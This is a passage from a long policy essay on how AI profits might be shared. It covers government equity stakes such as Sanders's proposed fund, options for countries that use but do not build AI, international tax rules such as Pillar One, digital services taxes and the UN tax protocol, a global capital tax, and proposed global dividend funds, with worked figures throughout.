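A government that owns AI shares loses money when it restricts AI companies. Axios gives the example of officials deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model while the government owns part of OpenAI. DeHaven notes that the government also buys from, taxes and investigates these companies. Prospect suggests that Altman may see a 5 percent government stake as cheap insurance against regulation, and points out that Norway still issues Arctic oil and gas licences despite its environmental commitments.

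Sanders proposes giving the public votes as well as money. The commissioners who ran the fund could not own AI shares or have worked for an AI company in the previous two years. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and environmental sustainability, along with financial solvency. Their representatives on company boards could put these goals ahead of profit without breaking their legal duties to shareholders.

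These rules would protect the commissioners' independence better than Congress's. Congress writes the laws on AI, and its members would have to explain to voters why the cheque had shrunk. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, so a 5 percent stake would add little to its interest in high profits. A 50 percent stake would add half of what remains after tax, or 39.5 percentage points, and nearly triple that interest.

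### Who gets nothing, and who loses

The findings in Sanders's bill describe AI as a product of humanity's collective intelligence and conclude that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but the bill would pay only Americans. A Kenyan novelist whose books helped train a model would receive nothing. Divided among everyone on earth, the same $350 billion would come to about $43 per person a year.

The bill doesn't define "the American people", so Congress would have to choose between residents and citizens. A residence rule like Alaska's could include foreign workers in the United States, who might send some of the money home. A citizenship rule, which OpenAI's wording suggests, could include Americans living abroad. Either way, very little money would leave the country.

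Foreign shareholders would lose far more. Sanders's $7 trillion implies that the companies are together worth $14 trillion. If foreigners own a fifth of them, as they do of American shares in general, their holdings are worth $2.8 trillion, and the new shares would transfer half of that, or $1.4 trillion, to the US government. Norway's fund would be among the losers. This estimate also assumes that dilution is the only thing that changes share prices.

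Customers abroad could be worse off too. If the US government owned half of Anthropic, it would gain from high prices in Kenya or Brazil and might defend those prices in trade negotiations. Altman's 5 percent and the gifts to children would take much less from foreign owners, but they would not give anything to the countries where those customers live either.

### What could a user country do?

A country without large AI developers may still control something those developers need. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British Labour politician Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, which would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helps a private company make a profit. Electricity is the most obvious thing Britain could bargain with. By July, 315 data-centre projects had applied for British grid connections, though some applications were probably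 speculative or duplicates. Companies such as Microsoft have received connection dates as late as 2033.

Suppose a data centre would earn £300 million a year and the government could connect it three years earlier. The owner would gain up to £900 million, so it might well agree to give the fund a tenth of the business. That share would pay £30 million a year, or about 43 pence per person in Britain. Byrne cites a count of 183 more projects under construction or in the planning system. If all of them made the same deal, each person would get about £80 a year. The £300 million figure is invented, and most data centres are probably smaller, so £80 is a generous estimate.

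Unlike the American plans, Byrne's fund could move income from foreign owners to a user country. But a share in a British data centre would give Britain no claim on what the developer earned elsewhere. Other users can't use the electricity that data centres consume, so the government would have to charge enough to make up for that loss. Countries where many homes and schools lack reliable power have much less to bargain with.

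Any country can buy shares in the listed AI companies instead. Suppose a country spends $1 billion a year on foreign AI and, as in the earlier Kenyan example, 30 percent of that ends up with the suppliers' shareholders. If shares cost 30 times yearly profit, the country would need $9 billion of them to earn the same $300 million, which few poor countries could afford.

The share price also reflects the profits that investors expect, so the country would do well only if AI companies did at least as well as expected. A government that has to borrow at 8 percent might get more from building power lines than from buying AI shares. The best argument for buying the shares is that they are a kind of insurance. If developers gain lasting market power and raise their prices, the country's firms would pay more for AI, but its shares would probably be worth more too. The shares may disappoint if competition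 keeps prices low, but the country would then get cheap AI.

A small holding would provide only a little insurance. Countries that sell oil or minerals could invest some of the revenue abroad, as Norway does. Pension funds could also hold more foreign shares where the law allows it. A fund that bought shares across the whole world market would own part of every large listed AI company and would also benefit if the profits went to firms that use AI. Schena lists Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, none of them poor, among the countries that have begun to bring AI-focused funds into their long-term plans.

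### Global principles and a coalition of democracies

AI developers have so far offered other countries ideas but no shares in a common fund. In June, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework for the United States and said its principles were "intended to be global". The main principles are to prepare institutions before jobs disappear, share AI's gains broadly and modernise the systems that workers depend on. Anthropic began with the United States because it is headquartered there and Americans use Claude more than people in any other country do.

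Anthropic wants every American to have an investment account, with priority for people whose jobs are most exposed to AI, and suggests that AI companies' shares could provide some of the money. Workers could withdraw savings to retrain or move. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses that come soon. It mentions AI sovereign wealth funds only as something to study in case unemployment rises above its historical peaks. Sanders's bill therefore makes Anthropic seem more supportive of such funds than this framework does.

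Other governments could copy the accounts but not their funding. Kenya could open an account for every citizen, but it has no large AI developer that it could tax in shares or ask for a donation. Anthropic acknowledges that the right policies depend partly on where companies develop the models. Its most useful advice for poorer countries is to invest in identity and payment systems, since only 52 percent of the world's people have any form of social protection. Such systems would let a government distribute money quickly, but it would still need a source of funding.

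In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes sharing AI's benefits within a coalition led by democracies. Members would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, defend one another and cooperate to support employment. They could also use trade and regulation to spread AI's economic benefits faster, including to developing countries. Amodei's example is a common approach to approving medicines, which would let companies test and sell AI-designed drugs sooner.

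This could matter more to a member country than a small dividend. Early access to a cheap malaria drug, for example, would be worth much more to Uganda than a few dollars per person. But Amodei does not propose a fund, a price limit or a minimum share for poor members. An approved drug may still cost far more than patients can pay, as happened with HIV treatment.

To join, countries would also have to reject AI-powered repression and meet the coalition's standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, and he wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. This pressure might persuade some governments to treat their people better. If it failed, people under the most repressive governments would go without the benefits, though few of them could have changed their government's decision.

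## Can taxes move AI profits to the countries where AI is used?

A country that owns no part of the AI companies can still try to tax what they earn from its people. But most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or a factory. The rule goes back to the League of Nations, which produced the first model treaties in 1928, when selling to a country on a large scale usually meant setting up in it. An AI developer can now serve Bangladesh from a data centre in Ohio. Facebook has about 65 million users in Bangladesh, more than a third of the population, but no office there (Saadoun, 2026, *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights*).

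A local office would not help much, because the company can still book the profit elsewhere. Suppose a developer's Bangladeshi subsidiary sells $100 million of subscriptions and pays its parent $95 million for the right to resell the model. That leaves the subsidiary $5 million, out of which it must cover its own costs. The law requires the two companies to use the price that unrelated companies would agree on, but tax officials have little to compare it with, because nobody sells the same model to an outsider on the same terms. Saadoun cites a study of six American technology companies that made nearly half of their sales abroad between 2015 and 2024 but paid only 30 percent of their taxes to foreign governments.

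One tax that works for user countries is value added tax, which many of them charge on digital services from abroad. However, it taxes local consumers, not the supplier's profit.

### The Pillar One formula

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tried to change the tax rules for the largest companies. In 2021, more than 135 countries agreed to a two-part deal. Pillar One would let countries tax companies that sell to their people, even if those companies have no office there. Pillar Two is a global minimum tax of 15 percent.

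Pillar One applies to companies with more than €20 billion in yearly revenue and a profit margin above 10 percent. Tax Foundation, an American think tank, notes that the revenue threshold may fall to €10 billion after seven years. The formula leaves the first 10 percent of margin where it is and reassigns a quarter of the rest:

reassigned profit = 25% × (profit − 10% × revenue)

A company with $100 billion in revenue and a 30 percent margin makes $30 billion in profit, of which $20 billion is above the 10 percent line. Countries divide a quarter of that $20 billion, or $5 billion, in proportion to the company's sales in each. A country with 1 percent of the sales, or $1 billion, could tax $50 million of profit. At a tax rate of 25 percent, it would collect $12.5 million, which is 1.25 percent of what its people and firms paid the company.

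Only part of the $5 billion would go to other countries, because the home country is a market too. If the company in the example earned a third of its revenue from foreign customers, about the same share as Anthropic in 2025, $1.67 billion of its profit would be reassigned abroad. Foreign governments together would collect about $417 million, or 1.4 percent of the company's total profit.

The formula's one attraction is that it would give customers no reason to expect higher prices. The countries that now tax the profit would have to give the company relief for the new tax, so their treasuries would bear most of the cost. The cost to the United States would be small. Tax Foundation cites a congressional estimate that it would lose about $1.4 billion in a single year, although American companies would generate around 70 percent of the reassigned profit.

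At their autumn 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would both pass the revenue test but fail the profit test. OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue in the third quarter, so it would owe nothing to any country, however many people there used ChatGPT. It might also owe nothing in the first year its profit is high enough to pass the test, because the rules take earlier years' margins into account and let companies carry losses forward. If Anthropic earned a 15 percent margin on revenue of $68 billion a year, its third-quarter rate, the formula would reassign $850 million of profit. A country with 1 percent of Anthropic's sales would collect about $2.1 million in tax.

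Nvidia would easily qualify. In the quarter when it made $36.0 billion of operating profit on $57.0 billion of revenue, the formula would have reassigned about $7.6 billion of that profit. But most of it would probably go to countries with data centres, where the chips end up, rather than to countries where people use AI. And no version of the formula applies to the biggest gains so far, which come from the rise in the value of AI shares. The country where a shareholder lives usually taxes those gains when the shareholder sells.

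The convention that would put Pillar One into effect has been ready since October 2023 but is still not in force, and its prospects are poor. When it came out, Taylor Wessing's *OECD publishes Pillar One convention* reported that Brazil, Colombia and India disagreed with parts of it. The United States is the larger obstacle. At least 30 countries that together host about 60 percent of the covered companies must ratify the convention, which effectively gives the United States a veto. In January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States.

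### The minimum tax, and why it mostly misses user countries

Pillar Two, unlike Pillar One, is in operation. Large groups have to pay at least 15 percent on their profits in each country where they operate. If a developer's Kenyan subsidiary made $10 million and paid only 5 percent because of a tax incentive, Kenya could add a top-up of $1 million. If Kenya didn't, the parent company's home country could collect the money instead. Kenya has passed a top-up tax, and EY (2026) reports that the OECD gave it provisional approval in May, along with those of the Bahamas, Kuwait and Oman.

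The minimum tax makes tax havens less useful, which could help user countries indirectly if companies then report more profit where they do business. But Kenya gains no tax from a developer that sells there directly from California, because a developer with no Kenyan subsidiary has no Kenyan profit on which to top up the tax. Under a deal reached in January 2026, other countries also gave up charging American groups for low-taxed profits booked elsewhere, though each can still top up the tax on profits booked within its borders. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, sees a pattern in which the United States gets a reform weakened and then avoids it anyway.

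### Taxing sales instead of profits

Many governments have stopped waiting and now tax sales. A digital services tax takes a few percent of a large company's local revenue from certain online services. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for technology companies, reports in *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026) that Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria collected about $3.6 billion from these taxes in 2025. That is roughly $14 per inhabitant. Most of these taxes date from before ChatGPT and target advertising, marketplaces and social media, so they may not cover subscriptions to AI models.

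Withholding taxes are broader, and the government can collect them from the local buyer rather than from the foreign company. Colombia lets foreign digital companies choose between a 10 percent withholding tax and a 3 percent tax on their digital income, according to PwC's *State of play of DSTs and other similar measures*. At the end of 2024, Kenya replaced its digital services tax with one that treats 10 percent of a foreign company's local digital sales as profit and taxes that profit at 30 percent, which also comes to 3 percent of sales.

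A third approach is a levy on AI use. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government, and Saadoun notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have since floated higher taxes on companies that benefit from AI. These levies are mostly still proposals. A fixed charge of $1 per million tokens would add 4 percent to the $25 price of Claude Opus 4.6 and 87 percent to the $1.15 price of MiniMax M2.5. It would fall hardest on the cheap open-weight models that hold prices down, and it would add a larger percentage every year as prices fell. A levy set as a percentage of the price avoids both problems. Neither version reaches a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, since there is no invoice to tax. A tax on computing power could reach that firm, but the country with the data centres would collect most of the money.

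| Tax | What it taxes | Who collects | Who may bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar One | Part of very high profits | Countries with customers | Mainly the home country's treasury |
| Global minimum tax | Profits taxed below 15% | The country where the profit is booked, or the parent's country | Shareholders, mostly |
| Digital services tax | Sales of certain online services | Countries with customers | Customers or shareholders |
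| Withholding tax | The fee paid abroad | The buyer's country | The buyer, if the contract says so; the home treasury, if it gives a credit |
| Levy on AI use | Tokens, AI sales or computing | Countries with users or with data centres | Customers, where suppliers compete |

The next table uses the earlier example of a company with $100 billion in revenue and a country that buys $1 billion of its services. ICTD's *The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services* (2026) explains a profit-based option for taxing digital services in the UN's model treaty. Under this option, the country multiplies 30 percent of local revenue by the company's profit margin and taxes the result at its normal rate, which is 25 percent in this example.

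| Tax | Calculation | Revenue at a 30% margin | Revenue if the company makes a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimum tax | No local subsidiary | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pillar One | 25% of $50m | $12.5m | Nothing |
| UN model, profit option | 25% of (30% × 30% × $1bn) | $22.5m | Nothing |
| Digital services tax of 3% | 3% of $1bn | $30m | $30m |
| Withholding tax of 10% | 10% of $1bn | $100m | $100m |

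Governments with small tax offices like taxes on sales because they raise more and don't depend on the company's accounts. But these taxes don't adjust for profit margins. A 10 percent withholding tax takes a third of the profit of a company with a 30 percent margin, while a company with a 5 percent margin owes twice its profit.

### Do customers end up paying?

Tax Foundation, which opposes digital services taxes, reports that Apple, Amazon and Google passed on the cost of Britain's 2 percent tax. It also cites a paper by the economists Dominika Langenmayr and Rohit Reddy Muddasani that puts most of the cost on European consumers. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* presents the opposing argument that large digital firms bear most of the tax themselves because they have so much market power.

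Either can be right, depending on competition. Suppose an AI service costs $15 to provide, and demand for it falls steadily as the price rises, reaching zero at $100. Competing suppliers charge $15. If the government takes 10 percent of sales, they have to charge $16.67 to cover the same cost, and customers pay the whole $1.67. A monopolist would charge $57.50 without the tax and $58.33 with it. The government collects $5.83 on each sale, of which customers pay 83 cents and the monopolist pays $5.

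A sales tax takes the most from a supplier when the supplier earns a large rent. Developers now compete too hard to earn large rents on sales, so firms and households in the user countries would probably pay most of the tax. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts also shift tax onto buyers by making them cover any withholding tax. A sales tax would still raise money for schools or clinics, but a country like Kenya could also raise that money through other taxes on its own people.

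A tax credit from the developer's home country could change that. If the United States subtracted Kenya's tax from what the developer owed at home, the developer would lose nothing and have no reason to raise its price. The money would come from the US Treasury. ICTD finds that most large exporting countries give no such credit for services supplied remotely unless a treaty requires it.

### The American threat

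On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened an immediate 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) quotes him as saying the tariff would override existing trade deals. A country that collects $30 million from the tax and sells $1 billion of clothes to the United States would find that risk hard to justify.

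It is less clear whether Trump could carry out the threat. In February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers, and the replacement he chose can last only 150 days. Herzfeld (2026), in *Mocking Up the Digital Services Tax War Games*, takes the ruling as a sign that the court will read the president's tariff powers narrowly. But Trump could still use Section 301, a law against unfair foreign practices that allows tariffs. In his first term, his administration opened investigations under that law into the digital taxes of nine countries.

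Some governments have given in to pressure without any tariff. By January 2026, Canada had abandoned its digital services tax, India had dropped its levy on digital advertising, and Malaysia had agreed not to tax American social media platforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System* (2026). Europe has held out longer. As of April, about half of the European countries in the OECD had announced, proposed or introduced a digital services tax, by Tax Foundation's count, and an earlier truce with Washington had lapsed. Brazil has proposed a digital services tax of 7 percent. India's retreat suggests that a large market is not enough to protect a country from this pressure, and most user countries have much less to bargain with than India.

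### The talks in Nairobi

African governments, led by Nigeria, have pushed since 2022 to move tax negotiations from the OECD to the United Nations, where every country has a seat. Delegates are meeting in Nairobi from 30 November to 10 December 2026, as Bajpai (2026) reports in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*. Three more sessions follow in 2027, and the final texts are due at the General Assembly that September. Only eight countries voted against the terms of the negotiation, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. The United States walked out in February 2025 and has said it will reject the result.

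The part that matters most for AI is a draft protocol on cross-border services. It would let a country tax automated digital services, meaning those supplied over the internet with minimal human involvement, when the consumers or end users are in that country or the user data comes from it, even if the provider has no office there. The draft's examples include cloud computing and search engines, according to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026). The list isn't exhaustive, so AI models probably qualify already, but developing countries want the text to name AI services. PwC's *UN tax negotiations move from concepts to treaty text* (2026) describes naming them as a way to keep the protocol up to date.

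The draft caps the tax at a percentage of the fee but leaves the percentage blank. A company could choose to pay tax on its profit instead, using a "reasonable allocation" that takes local sales into account. The revenue would depend heavily on how "reasonable" is defined. If it meant a full proportional share, the country in the earlier example could tax $300 million of profit and collect $75 million, six times as much as under Pillar One. If negotiators settled on something like the UN model, the country would collect $22.5 million.

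Companies could also exploit the rules. In ICTD's analysis, Frederik Heitmüller warns that a company might place a few employees in a country so that only the income from their work was taxable there. Two countries might also claim the right to tax the same payment. If a Kenyan company buys an AI licence for its staff in Uganda, Kenya could claim the tax because the payer is there, and Uganda because the users are.

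The hardest issue is how the protocol would change existing treaties. Treaties already cover about 81 percent of the world's services imports, so the protocol would change little if it applied only between countries that have no treaty with each other. Many European governments want to choose which of their treaties it changes, and China also wants flexibility. The African Group and India want the main rules to bind every country that joins.

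Tax treaties cover only 11 percent of low-income countries' services imports, compared with 76 percent for lower-middle-income countries. Most low-income countries can therefore already tax foreign AI services at any rate they choose, and a protocol with a low maximum rate could cost them revenue. Their main problem is that they buy so little AI. In return for accepting the maximum, exporting countries that joined would give developers a credit for the tax, making it less likely that local customers end up paying it. If the United States stayed out, a Kenyan tax on a developer selling from San Francisco would earn no credit under the protocol, and Kenya would have no protection from tariffs. The protocol could do more if American developers sold through subsidiaries in countries that had joined, which might include Ireland.

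A revised draft of the main convention came out on 16 November. According to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*, it includes some of governments' demands but leaves several of the most important questions open. The Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025) reports that on the fourth day of the session, African delegates asked to change a promise to "explore" measures against harmful tax practices into a promise to "adopt" them. Spain, Switzerland and Mexico were among those opposed. A treaty in 2027 looks quite possible, but it looks unlikely to move much AI profit without American cooperation.

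### A global tax on capital

All these taxes are designed for an economy where most people still live mainly on wages and governments also want a share of a few companies' profits. Trammell and Patel consider a fully automated economy, where they think a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

The tax has to be global because of tax competition. If an investor had equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raised its tax, the investor would leave the old machines where they are and put all new investment in the other country. At a return of 5 percent a year, it would take nearly a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much capital as the high-tax one. If machines could double themselves every year, it would take less than a year. Some robot factories might go to international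 waters, outside any country's jurisdiction. Trammell and Patel add that governments can put pressure on a tax haven today because its real economy is small, but a haven full of factories that build more factories could outgrow the countries putting pressure on it.

The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that an agreement among governments would solve only half of the problem, because savers can escape a global tax without moving anything, by saving less. If people save only when they can earn at least 5 percent a year after tax, a 50 percent tax on returns means machines must earn 10 percent before tax. Machines that would have earned 7 percent don't get built, and workers earn less because they have fewer machines to work with.

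We can use the cube-root rule from the earlier discussion of catch-up growth to roughly estimate the effect of a tax on capital income. Suppose machines lose 10 percent of their value each year and workers receive two thirds of output. A 50 percent tax on the net income from capital eventually shrinks the stock of machines by 35 percent and output by 13 percent. For every $100 of output before the tax, wages fall from $66.70 to $57.70, and the tax raises $7.20. Even if the government gave workers all of the revenue, they would have $64.90, less than they earned before the tax.

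Albrecht expects AI to make this worse, because the more easily workers and machines can replace each other, the more sharply firms cut back on machines when machines become expensive. He also doubts that wages' share of income will ever fall to zero. AI hardware can lose perhaps 30 percent of its value a year as better models arrive, so the return on new machines would have to stay above 33 percent a year forever for capital to grow without limit.

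This last point weakens his case against the tax, though. Companies can normally deduct the value their equipment loses. If machines lose 30 percent of their value a year and savers want a 3 percent return, a 50 percent tax on the profit left after that deduction raises the return a machine has to earn from 33 to 36 percent. By the same arithmetic as before, wages fall by about 4 percent instead of 13, and if workers receive the revenue, they end up almost as well off as without the tax.

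Albrecht is persuasive about the decades in which people still work, but less so about the end point, when there are no wages left for the tax to reduce. Someone who owns nothing would then have no income without redistribution. Redistribution would slow growth in that world, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge. Suppose capital earns 10 percent a year and its owners spend half of that. The economy grows by 5 percent a year without a tax, by 4 percent if governments take a tenth of capital income, and by 3 percent if they take a fifth. People without capital get twice as much from the higher tax at first, but after about 70 years they would get more from the lower one.

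Some taxes would do less harm. Trammell and Patel now note that a flat tax on consumption would not discourage saving, since it takes the same share whether people spend now or later, but they think it would still leave ownership concentrated. It would also raise little for a country that uses AI, because the owners of AI mostly spend their money elsewhere. Taxing land and other natural resources doesn't reduce their supply, but they earn too small a share of the world's income for the tax to raise much. Taxing rents, the profits beyond what investors required, is more promising, because a developer with large rents would still have built its data centres for somewhat less profit. Pillar One is designed to tax only rents by exempting profits up to 10 percent of revenue. It raises so little partly because that exemption is generous and partly because it applies to only a quarter of the rest.

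A global agreement on tax rates would not settle which countries get the revenue. If each government taxed its own residents' capital and kept the proceeds, the United States would collect most of the tax on AI shares, and Kenya would collect almost none. Trammell and Patel think redistribution between countries would be even more valuable in an automated world than it is today, but they call it "even more utopian" than the tax.

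## What would a global dividend pay, and could it be run?

A global dividend would pay people in all countries from a shared fund or tax, instead of letting each government keep what it collects. No such dividend exists yet, but several groups have designed one. Governments have also applied the principle in two United Nations agreements that commit them to share income from common resources.

### The claim to a share

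Developers trained their models on books, code, websites and research that people produced over centuries, and paid for little of it. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* compares this to an oil company extracting value from land where a community has always lived. Anna Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, makes a similar case for the Windfall Trust and suggests that if AI companies want broad exemptions from copyright law, the rest of society could ask for an income in return.

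The claim has two versions, and very different people would be paid under each. The first is that the people who produced the training data should be paid for it. Nearly half of all web pages are in English, so most of that money would go to rich countries, and a farmer in Niger who has never been online would get almost nothing. A global dividend needs the second version, which is that human knowledge is a common inheritance and everyone has an equal claim to it, whether or not they have written anything.

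The idea goes back at least to Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice* (1797), which argued that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone. Landowners could keep the value of their improvements but owed the community a "ground-rent" for the land itself. Paine wanted to use this rent to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. By the same reasoning, an AI developer may keep the value its engineers and computers added but owes something for the knowledge it started with.

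It is hard to say how much common knowledge contributes to AI's value. A surveyor can compare a bare field with a drained and fenced one, but common knowledge has no market price. If ten developers train on the same library and compete for customers, none of them can charge extra for what the library contributed, so people who use AI already receive a share through lower prices. The claim to a dividend is stronger for people who can't use AI, and wherever a developer faces little competition.

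### Property, incentives and fellow citizens

One objection is that developers have taken nothing from anybody, because a novel used to train a model is still there for everyone to read, whereas oil is gone once a company has pumped and sold it. This is a fair criticism of the oil comparison. However, OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their services to train competing models, even though that wouldn't use up their models either. It is awkward for them to protect their own knowledge as property while treating other people's as free.

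The argument may also apply too widely, because surgeons, carmakers and novelists all depend on inherited knowledge. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, accepted this. He estimated that about 90 percent of income in rich countries comes from what he called social capital, mainly shared knowledge and institutions. He thought this justified a high tax on everyone's income, with part of the revenue paid out as a basic income. Anyone who agrees with Simon has a reason to tax all large incomes, including those from AI. Supporters of a fund financed only by taxes on AI need a further reason, such as the possibility that models will replace the people whose work trained them.

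The effect on developers' incentives depends on whether the fund taxes revenue or only rents. Equal Right suggests a levy of 10 to 15 percent on a developer's revenue above $1 billion. At the lower rate, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay $900 million, which is 60 percent of its profit if its margin is 15 percent, and 18 percent if its margin is 50 percent. Taxing only rents would weaken incentives less, but a developer that made a loss would then pay nothing. Critics also worry that recipients would stop working. In a large trial in Kenya, people who received about 75 cents a day did not work less overall, though many moved from wage labour into their own small businesses.

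A different objection comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 2005 that people owe economic fairness to those who live under the same government, because it makes laws in their name. In his view, people should help foreigners in desperate need but don't owe them an equal share. Congress could then rightly reserve an AI dividend for Americans. Supporters of a global dividend can answer that common ownership makes the payment a debt, so if Kenyans own part of the world's knowledge, Congress has no right to give their part to Americans.

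They can also accept Nagel's view and appeal to need. Suppose a fund like the one Sanders proposes paid out $350 billion a year and sent a tenth of it abroad. Each American would receive $918 a year instead of $1,020. The other $35 billion would provide about $44 for each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day at American prices. This reply is more convincing because it doesn't depend on who owns human knowledge, but it supports payments to the poorest people rather than equal payments to everyone.

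### Four designs

The Windfall Trust's version would make regular payments to individuals, starting in the poorest communities and expanding to others as the money grew. Yelizarova wants people to have a firmer legal right to the payments than Alaskans have to their dividend, which the state legislature can cut. Her model is the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American nation that pays each member $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year out of casino revenue. Tribal law protects the payments, and a trust holds children's shares until they grow up.

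She has not settled on a source of money. She considers the Windfall Clause insufficient because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. Her alternatives are taxes, shares in AI companies and their suppliers, and a rule requiring firms that automate much of their workforce to pay into the fund to keep their access to advanced AI. Every leading developer would have to enforce that rule. Otherwise a firm could switch to one that didn't, or run an open-weight model.

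Yelizarova also warns against handing out shares that people don't understand. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state-owned companies, many who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became enormously rich. She credits Czechoslovakia's better results to public education and a more stable economy. But some Czech fund managers stripped assets from the companies they controlled, so education was not enough protection. Giving people a right to payments, and barring them from selling that right, would be safer.

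Equal Right's fund would combine six sources: the levy on developers' revenue, a tax on AI chips and data centres, a royalty on training data, a charge on companies that replace workers, shares in AI companies, and a tax on the extra profits that AI brings to established technology companies. The fund would pay part of the money to every eligible citizen and invest the rest in retraining and public services. Equal Right leaves open whether "every" means everyone in a state, a country or the world, which is the most important question for people in user countries.

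The economist Noreena Hertz (2026) wants the largest AI and cloud companies to pay a small levy, based on either their profits or their use of computing, into an International AI Dividend Fund. The money would go to the countries that automation hits hardest. This would suit the Philippines, which has many call-centre workers, but would suit Niger poorly, because automation threatens a much larger share of jobs in high-income countries. If the fund paid for each threatened job, a rich country without AI companies would receive about three times as much per worker as a poor one, by the World Bank's figures.

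By far the largest plan comes from the World Inequality Lab, a Paris research group whose best-known member is the economist Thomas Piketty. The *Global Justice Report* (Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) proposes global taxes on the wealth and income of roughly the richest 1 percent, whether or not they made their money from AI. Piketty told Daily Maverick (2026) that the rich could pay the wealth tax by handing over part of their portfolios instead of cash. Those assets would build up a World Sovereign Fund.

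According to the Global Justice Project's *Chapter 2. How to Get There*, the fund would reach 60 percent of yearly world output by 2035, or about a tenth of the world's capital. It would help pay for "country dividends", which governments would receive in equal amounts per inhabitant to spend on climate investment, health and education. The dividends would peak in the 2030s at about €1,900 per person a year, in euros adjusted for local prices. Of this, €630 would go to health, more than five times what sub-Saharan Africa now spends per person, and €420 to education, about twice what the region now spends.

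The plan's long-run payouts would be moderate. After 2060, country dividends would equal nearly 5 percent of the fund's value each year, close to the share Alaska withdraws from its fund. Building the fund would be difficult, because the wealth tax would have to raise 8 to 10 percent of world output every year until 2029, or about $10 trillion to $12 trillion a year. That yearly amount is more than the one-time total Sanders's bill would take. The Global Justice Project's *Summary* puts the plan's average yearly spending up to 2060 at 10.3 percent of world output. Aid and the budgets of the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank together now come to less than 0.4 percent of world output.

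| Design | Source of money | Recipients | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Trust | Undecided; perhaps shares, taxes or fees from firms that automate | Individuals, poorest communities first | A new global institution, not yet designed |
| Equal Right | Five levies and company shares | Every eligible citizen, plus retraining and services | A fund with a set mandate, otherwise undecided |
| Hertz | A levy on AI and cloud companies | Countries hardest hit by automation | Undecided |
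| World Inequality Lab | Taxes on the richest 1%, later investment income | Governments, by population | A new international body in which every inhabitant of the world has an equal voice |

A fifth idea is to pay people for useful work. The Environmental Change Institute at Oxford describes a proposal by Francesco Fuso Nerini to reward people for work such as restoring ecosystems or distributing food, once AI and other people have checked the work. This could send money across borders and give people a purpose as well as an income. But somebody would have to pay for the checking, and people too old or ill to work would get nothing.

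### What $350 billion would pay

Sanders's $350 billion a year is a useful test sum, though he intends it for Americans.

$350 billion / 8.2 billion people = $43 a year each

$350 billion / 800 million people in extreme poverty = $437 a year each

For someone in extreme poverty, $43 a year is only 12 cents a day. The $437 comes to $1.20 a day, which would buy more where they live than in the United States. If local prices were 40 percent of American ones, it would be worth $3 a day, which is the poverty line.

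Rich governments now give about $180 billion a year in official aid. Adding $350 billion would nearly triple that. Most aid is spent on things like hospitals, disaster relief and hosting refugees rather than given to people as cash. The next table divides several sums equally among the recipients.

| Yearly sum | Per person on earth | Per person in extreme poverty |
|---|---|---|
| $11.6bn: a 10% levy on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue above $1bn each | $1.41 | $15 |
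| $180bn: official aid | $22 | $225 |
| $350bn: the payout Sanders expects | $43 | $437 |
| $3tn: a dollar a day for everyone | $365 | $3,750 |

Paying everyone in the world a dollar a day would take a fund of $60 trillion, half of a year's world output, if the fund paid out 5 percent a year. Equal Right expects its levy to raise tens of billions of dollars a year at the industry's current size. Even at a levy rate of 15 percent, OpenAI and Anthropic would together pay only $17.4 billion, so that estimate depends on collecting a lot from other companies.

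Dividing money equally among the poor requires knowing who they are. In 2025 Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock, Paul Niehaus and colleagues estimated what it would cost to nearly end extreme poverty with cash when officials can't observe exactly how poor each household is. Using surveys from 23 countries that are home to about half of the world's poorest people, they estimated that cutting the poverty rate there from 12 percent to 1 percent would cost $170 billion a year. For the whole world, they put the cost at roughly 0.3 percent of output, or about $360 billion on a gross world product of $120 trillion.

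With perfect information, the cost would be less than a fifth of that. Giving everyone in those countries a basic income large enough to have the same effect would cost about five times as much. So $350 billion a year could come close to ending extreme poverty if most of the money went to the people who need it, but would barely reduce it if everyone on earth received the same amount.

### Sharing the seabed

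Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of humankind. No country can own it, and countries must fairly share the financial benefits of mining it. The International Seabed Authority, which has 172 member states, has been responsible for this since the convention took effect in 1994.

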